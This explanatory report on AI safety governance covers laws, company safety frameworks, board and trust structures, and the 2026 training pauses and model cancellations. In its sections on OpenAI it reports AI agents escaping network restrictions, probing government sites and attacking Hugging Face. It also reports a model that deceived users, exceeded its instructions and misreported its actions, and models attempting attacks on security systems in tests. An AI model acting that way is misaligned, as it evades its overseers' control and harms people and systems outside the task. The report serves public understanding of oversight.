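# Who can bind AI developers and deployers to safety decisions

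## What it means to have authority over an AI safety decision

Authority over an AI safety decision is the power to decide whether a company may train, use, sell or keep running an AI system that someone thinks is dangerous. Most disputes over these decisions concern general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text, images and code and can then write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, so few companies do it. Those companies run most of the safety tests on their own systems and make most of the decisions that follow.

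AI safety decisions can involve very large dangers. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law included in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one such incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

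### Developers, deployers and frontier models

A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not they built it. The EU's AI Act calls a developer that places a model on the market a "provider". Its definition of a deployer, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hospital that drafts letters with a chatbot is a deployer, but a patient who asks the same chatbot about a rash is not.

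One company can be both a developer and a deployer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, while many other firms build products on models they did not train. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A safety decision about a system may leave the underlying model unchanged, as when OpenAI adds a new filter to ChatGPT.

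A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators tend to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A company becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The main advantage of a computation threshold is that a company can usually work out in advance whether it will cross it. But computation is only a proxy for capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while the model is answering. California's count does not include the computation used while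 answering.

### The points at which someone can decide

The first decisions are whether to start training a model and, once training begins, whether to continue. The main run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so there is time to stop it partway. OpenAI has paused training of some capable models while it strengthens safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

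Internal deployment comes next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This is easy to overlook because nothing has gone on sale. Yet staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes companies using systems internally for a long time before releasing them to the public. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use needs separate provisions. But the EU definition of putting a system into service includes supply for a company's "own use", though Kwon and Casper find the boundaries of the European rules unclear.

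A company can then give limited access to chosen customers or testers, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. Public release is the decision that attracts attention, and a company can cancel a release late, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Safety decisions continue after a model is released. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add filters, retrain it, remove tools or cut off a user. Updating a model is also a safety decision, because an update can make it more dangerous. California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each large developer to describe how it decides what counts as substantial.

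The last type of decision is withdrawal. European law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which retrieves or disables a system that deployers already have. If people access a model over the internet, the developer can do both by switching it off.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. Once a developer publishes weights for download, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

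Once a model's weights are public, only partial remedies exist. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem either, because a user with the weights can train the refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It concludes that developers should set their danger thresholds more conservatively when they plan to publish weights, since they cannot later monitor use or roll the model back.

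Open release can still be reasonable, because it lets outsiders inspect a model, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and researchers with little money do serious work. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, which limits who can misuse them. But the whole decision has to be made at the time of release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of rules and practice in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for making it. Theft of a model would have much the same result as publication, without anyone having decided to release it.

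### Binding authority, advice, promises and control

Binding authority is the power to make a decision that a company must obey, backed by a legal or contractual sanction. Much AI oversight is weaker. An outside tester who reports that a model is dangerous is giving advice, and the 20 companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 made voluntary promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which companies may choose whether to give the government access to a model before release. By contrast, a binding export-control directive of 12 June 2026 barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

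Some laws bind a company to safety commitments that it chose itself. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is the developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty.

Effective control is the practical ability to decide what happens to a model, whoever holds the legal power. A developer whose model runs on its own servers has it. A cloud company that rents out the computers also has it to a degree, because it can cut off a customer in real time, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe. A thief with a copy of the weights has effective control but no right to it. A regulator may have every legal power over a model that thousands of people have downloaded but no practical way to shut it down.

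California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

### Rules or orders, before or after

A government can set a rule in advance, such as California's 10^26 threshold, for every company that meets some description, or it can give an order about one model, such as the June directive. A rule lets companies plan and treats rivals alike, but whoever writes it has to guess what the dangers will be. An order can respond to what a model has just been found to do, but it leaves more room for favouritism. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that officials with the power to cut companies off from computing might use it against firms the governing party dislikes.

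Authority over a release can be exercised before or after it happens. An approval system stops a company from releasing a model until someone agrees, while liability lets the company release it at any time but makes it pay if people are hurt. Curl and Rozenshtein find prevention more valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, and that seems plainly right for a biological weapon. But there is no settled definition of "safe enough", and developers may learn to tune a model to pass the required evaluations without making it safer. Liability avoids the need to predict harm, and the prospect of paying can make a company careful beforehand. But the victims bear the loss first and must then show which of several companies caused it, and the company responsible may not have the money to compensate them. A developer with $500 million of revenue could not pay for many incidents of the size California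 calls catastrophic.

### Five questions to ask of any authority

These distinctions reduce to five questions, which apply to a chief executive as well as to a court.

1. Who decides? The answer should be a person or body with a name. "The company" is usually too vague, because its officers and directors may disagree.
2. Over which decision? A power over public release may not reach training or internal deployment.
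3. On what trigger? It might be an amount of computation, a test result, an injury or a complaint. A power that waits for an injury cannot prevent the first one.
4. With what order and what sanction? Some bodies can stop a release. Others can only demand a document or a fine, and a fine may be small enough to treat as a cost.
5. Subject to whose review? A company that thinks an order is wrong may be able to go to court, and it matters whether it must obey in the meantime.

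### An invented example

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a new model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to launch the model in the United States from its own servers. A week before the launch, an employee whose job is to assess catastrophic risks finds that the model can give a novice expert-level help in producing a dangerous virus, and that the filters do not catch it.

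Larkfield's chief executive, or whichever officer its safety framework puts in charge of releases, could stop the launch. The board could also stop it by overruling that officer. If Larkfield rents its computers, the cloud company could make the launch impossible, though doing so might breach its contract. A federal agency or a judge could intervene only after learning of the launch. The agency could then act if an existing statute applied, and the judge could act if someone with a right to sue did so in time.

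The employee can only advise, unless Larkfield's framework gives the safety team a veto. The same is true of outside testers and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models before release under voluntary agreements with several developers. If Larkfield launches in breach of its own framework, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53 of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the company's annual revenue, but the Act provides no power to halt the launch.

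Larkfield's customers would not know, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports under the Act, probably wouldn't either. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but AGORA's text of the Act defines that as actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so a worrying test result would not count. Larkfield must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at the same time as the launch, so the state might first read about the virus on the day the public gets the model. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem in this sort of arrangement, because regulators need information to oversee a company, but only oversight would compel the company to provide it.

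An employee can get around that by telling the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Act forbids Larkfield from punishing her for doing so if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The answers would change if Larkfield were publishing the weights. Anyone who could stop the launch would have to do so by Tuesday, because none of them could undo it afterward. The answers would also change if the chief executive cancelled the launch but let Larkfield's engineers keep using the model. Larkfield would then have no duty to publish a launch report, and the state would rely on a confidential summary of risks from internal use, which it receives every three months by default.

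## Who decides inside an AI company

Where no law or contract applies, the company that built a model decides whether to keep training it, use it or sell it. Like the Larkfield employee, safety staff at the largest developers mostly have no veto over a launch. They test the model and make a recommendation, and senior executives decide. Anthropic is a partial exception, because its policy has a second officer approve decisions alongside the chief executive.

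### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. Under the framework, staff first test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in a dangerous field such as cyberattack. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

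The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approving the deployment, further evaluation or stronger protection, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. The company's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), defined leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

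GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, which it had concluded the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, so in this case the pause matched a written rule.

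By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, meaning it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported this in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

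Those are large improvements, but it is hard to say whether they were enough. *Path to Astra* does not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or who accepted the recommendation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for generally not setting a level of assurance. The executives who want to launch a model therefore also have considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe enough.

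At OpenAI, staff below the chief executive have one real power to stop work. Since August 2026, the company's monitoring system has paged the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This power applies to training runs and evaluations but not to product launches, which safety staff can influence only by persuasion. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

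### Anthropic

Anthropic organises its decisions around a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, promptly afterwards.

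In one case, Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the report rather than just be told afterwards. This applies when a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis.

Anthropic can release a new model between reports, but it publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. This appears to give the officer a veto, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts it among the policy's "veto points". But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no special protection for an officer who refuses, so the veto would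 work only if the officer were stubborn.

Other employees can object but cannot stop a launch. At least 200 of them see the unredacted risk report, and anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. An outside review is required only if a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and the company has cut important material from the public report. The trust can ask for a review at other times, but reviewers only publish their opinions.

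### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies. Outsiders cannot tell from this phrase whether the body is a committee of researchers or a group of Google executives, or whether the chief executive can overrule it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

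METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level and would stop developing one at its "critical" level. xAI's 2025 framework makes "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

### OpenAI's training halt in September 2026

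On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps. It said it would never resume training the model involved.

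News of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months. The first followed a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI attributes the decision to "we", which could mean the chief executive, the research leadership or a wider group. The company said it stopped training because its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once that assumption failed, OpenAI no longer had an argument that training was safe. Stopping was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but the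 company cited the failed safety case rather than a particular clause.

The episode also showed that staff had the authority on paper to stop a run but were slow to use it. The run did not halt automatically as it should have, and there was confusion over whether anyone ought to halt it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, well beyond the 30 minutes that OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alarms.

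### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

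Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell people what it had or hadn't done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that sticks strictly to its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle, while one that pushes through may exceed its authority.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the cancellation to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. If so, their concerns were enough to stop a flagship product a few weeks before launch, without any formal veto. But Jain's public explanation does not make clear whether she, the chief executive or someone else made the decision.

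It is also unclear which rule the model failed. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards against a Critical model's own unauthorised actions, and a model that exceeds its instructions could plausibly fail that requirement. But the Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for honesty, so "the bar" may have been a standard that OpenAI uses for products generally. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the model came to passing, or whether a slightly less deceptive one would have gone on sale.

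### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

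Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his view that six weeks is "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, first listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that the delay did not frighten investors.

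Amodei was the public face of the decision to delay. Under Anthropic's policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make such a decision, and no board vote would have been required. It is less clear whether the policy required the delay. Since April 2026, the policy has expressly stated that Anthropic may pause in circumstances its commitments do not cover. A voluntary decision "to hold ourselves to a higher standard", as Amodei put it, fits that wording.

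Another possibility is that Anthropic's own policy required it to delay. Earlier in November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary in Swedish. WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. One of the policy's thresholds concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but by a stricter measure. If Anthropic had crossed that threshold while clearly ahead of its competitors, the policy would have obliged it to delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. Amodei's stated reasons do not establish that this happened, and an outsider could not judge in January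 whether progress was "unsatisfactory".

People who want slower development disagree about how much such decisions are worth. After OpenAI's summer pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to (Axios). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less satisfied with the slowdowns companies had made by early September, and told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The later decisions don't really provide that kind of pacing, since the executives who ordered each halt could also end it.

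### How far a framework binds its author

A safety framework starts as a voluntary policy, and Anthropic describes its own as one. Even where a state such as California can enforce a framework, the enforceable document may not be the best-known one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise addresses California's legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore be harder to enforce.

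The people a framework restrains can usually help change it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but need not give earlier notice. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

Anthropic also judges most of its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Its policy page includes that account and its judgment that the lapses posed minimal risk (Anthropic 2026). Part of its remedy was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six, for the sensible reason that rushed tests are worse tests. Still, a rule constrains a company less if the company can relax it after breaking it. The policy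 now provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Frameworks influence what companies do. OpenAI's August pause followed a threshold it had written down in advance, and the company said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A published promise also gives employees and journalists something to cite when executives would prefer to ignore it. But a company can rewrite the promise if commercial pressure against it is strong enough.

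### Weaker commitments and rival clauses

When OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, it dropped its promise not to release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new framework still requires safeguards for models rated High. OpenAI said it had streamlined its risk levels so that each one led to specific commitments. It also downgraded persuasion as a risk category, which Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) was a mistake.

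The same revision lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, especially the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

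Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

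Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept a duty to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

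thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly but accuses it of breaking promises that people had relied on. The damage, on this view, goes beyond one policy, because companies and governments will find it harder to coordinate if nobody believes a laboratory's commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, sees some value in the new risk reports. They give Anthropic a way to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. That is more candid than most companies would be, though a warning from a company that then goes ahead is an odd kind of restraint.

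Anthropic's own delay in November counts somewhat against its reasoning. The company announced a delay of at least six weeks without making it conditional on any competitor's actions, which suggests that a leading company can sustain a short unilateral pause. The same might not be true of a year-long pause, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

Later revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed its threshold for automated research to try to capture only runaway improvement. Under the new version, AI could speed up the work dramatically without crossing the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Google's April 2026 revision raised its security standard against misuse and added a lower tier of capabilities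 to track, but Google maintains that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

Rival clauses make some sense for a single company, but when several developers have them, each can point to another, and the least careful one can end up setting the standard for the rest. Each company also judges its competitors' safeguards from outside, often with poor information and an interest in the answer. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve such a case, which is at least one check on this.

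## Boards, owners and charity law

A company's directors can overrule its chief executive, and can dismiss one who refuses to give way. So the executives who ordered the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic answer to their boards. But stockholders normally elect the directors and want the product on sale. Both companies have used corporate law to reduce stockholders' influence over the board. At OpenAI a charity appoints the directors, and at Anthropic a trust whose members own no stock elects most of them.

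### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the duties of an ordinary company's directors ultimately benefit its stockholders.

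This still leaves directors room for caution. If Larkfield were an ordinary corporation, its board could lawfully delay the model that helps novices make a virus, because an epidemic traced to Larkfield would ruin its stockholders too, and courts rarely second-guess directors who act carefully and in good faith. The case is harder when caution costs stockholders money and benefits only outsiders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

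A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must balance against profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves directors wide discretion, so Larkfield's directors could defend either delaying the model or launching it. If they ignored the public purpose altogether, only stockholders could sue, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of OpenAI's critics. Anthropic thought the corporate form inadequate by itself because, as its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the form does not make directors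 accountable to anyone except stockholders.

Companies can also divide their stock into classes with different rights. Founders often use this to keep control after selling most of the company. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Share classes can also give the right to elect directors to a body with no financial stake in the company.

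### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to release the business from the nonprofit's control. Two state attorneys general could review the proposal because the nonprofit is a charity. California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both let OpenAI turn the business into a public benefit corporation, but only after obtaining nearly identical commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the exact terms.

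The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission, sells its main assets or creates most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors.

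The memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than balancing, because a Larkfield director under the same clause could not weigh the lost sales at all. The clause does not expressly extend to other subjects where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

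The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has the power to enforce that duty. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. According to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, the committee has three other members, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024.

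This committee can veto a launch, which OpenAI's safety staff cannot do. The memorandum expressly mentions releases, but it is less clear whether the committee could also stop a training run or internal use. That depends on what "relating to safety and security" means, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The Preparedness Framework doesn't help, because it predates the agreements and, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out, still leaves out the committee's power to stop a deployment.

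### Who could sue if OpenAI broke the terms

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give "advance notice" before a material change to the committee's authority, with no minimum period. None of these provisions requires the attorney general's consent. An attorney general who objected would have to negotiate or go to court, possibly within three weeks.

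Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fixed penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach, presumably starting with an order to comply. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so employees and members of the public seem to have no claim of their own under it.

Both attorneys general also have an older, general power over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members would have breached their duties to the nonprofit's mission. This power may be the more useful of the two, since it covers the quality of a decision as well as whether OpenAI followed the procedure. But using it would be slow, and a breach would be hard to prove without the committee's records.

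Other possible plaintiffs have weaker motives. The nonprofit could try to enforce its contract with the company, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. Stockholders could complain that directors neglected the mission, but few are likely to sue over a profitable product released too soon.

The arrangement relies heavily on two elected officials and their successors. The California memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a more accommodating attorney general could agree to do so. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, one observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked for changes. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI is not planning to list before 2027.

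### How the committee has used its power

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, Kolter testified that the committee had "formally requested" delays twice. He said its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

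This is the best evidence that the veto works in ordinary cases. But Kolter's testimony, as related in Not For Private Gain, doesn't include when or why the committee intervened. It is also unclear what part, if any, the committee played in the later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment separately in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases and "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission. It based the second rating largely on the July attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and restarted cyber evaluations three days later, and around 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI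 took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

Those are serious failures, but they don't show that any director put profit ahead of the mission. Staff seem to have made the decisions the review describes while responding to alerts, possibly without any director hearing of them. That suggests a different weakness, which is that a committee can only veto what it knows about. The public record does not show whether anyone told this committee about the earlier escapes.

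It would also need time and help to find out for itself. Its members are part-time, and the review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although it can veto releases. The agreements also required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, but as of the September review OpenAI had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

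The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed. It owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, and will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this incentive could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercises its power through board elections rather than a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, and Anthropic bars them from having a financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

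The trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot halt a release itself, so the trustees would have to persuade the directors to do so or replace them. Those directors would weigh profit against the public benefit, since the S-1's description of their duties includes nothing like OpenAI's mission-only rule.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the trust's majority to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty by October, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority by filling the seat.

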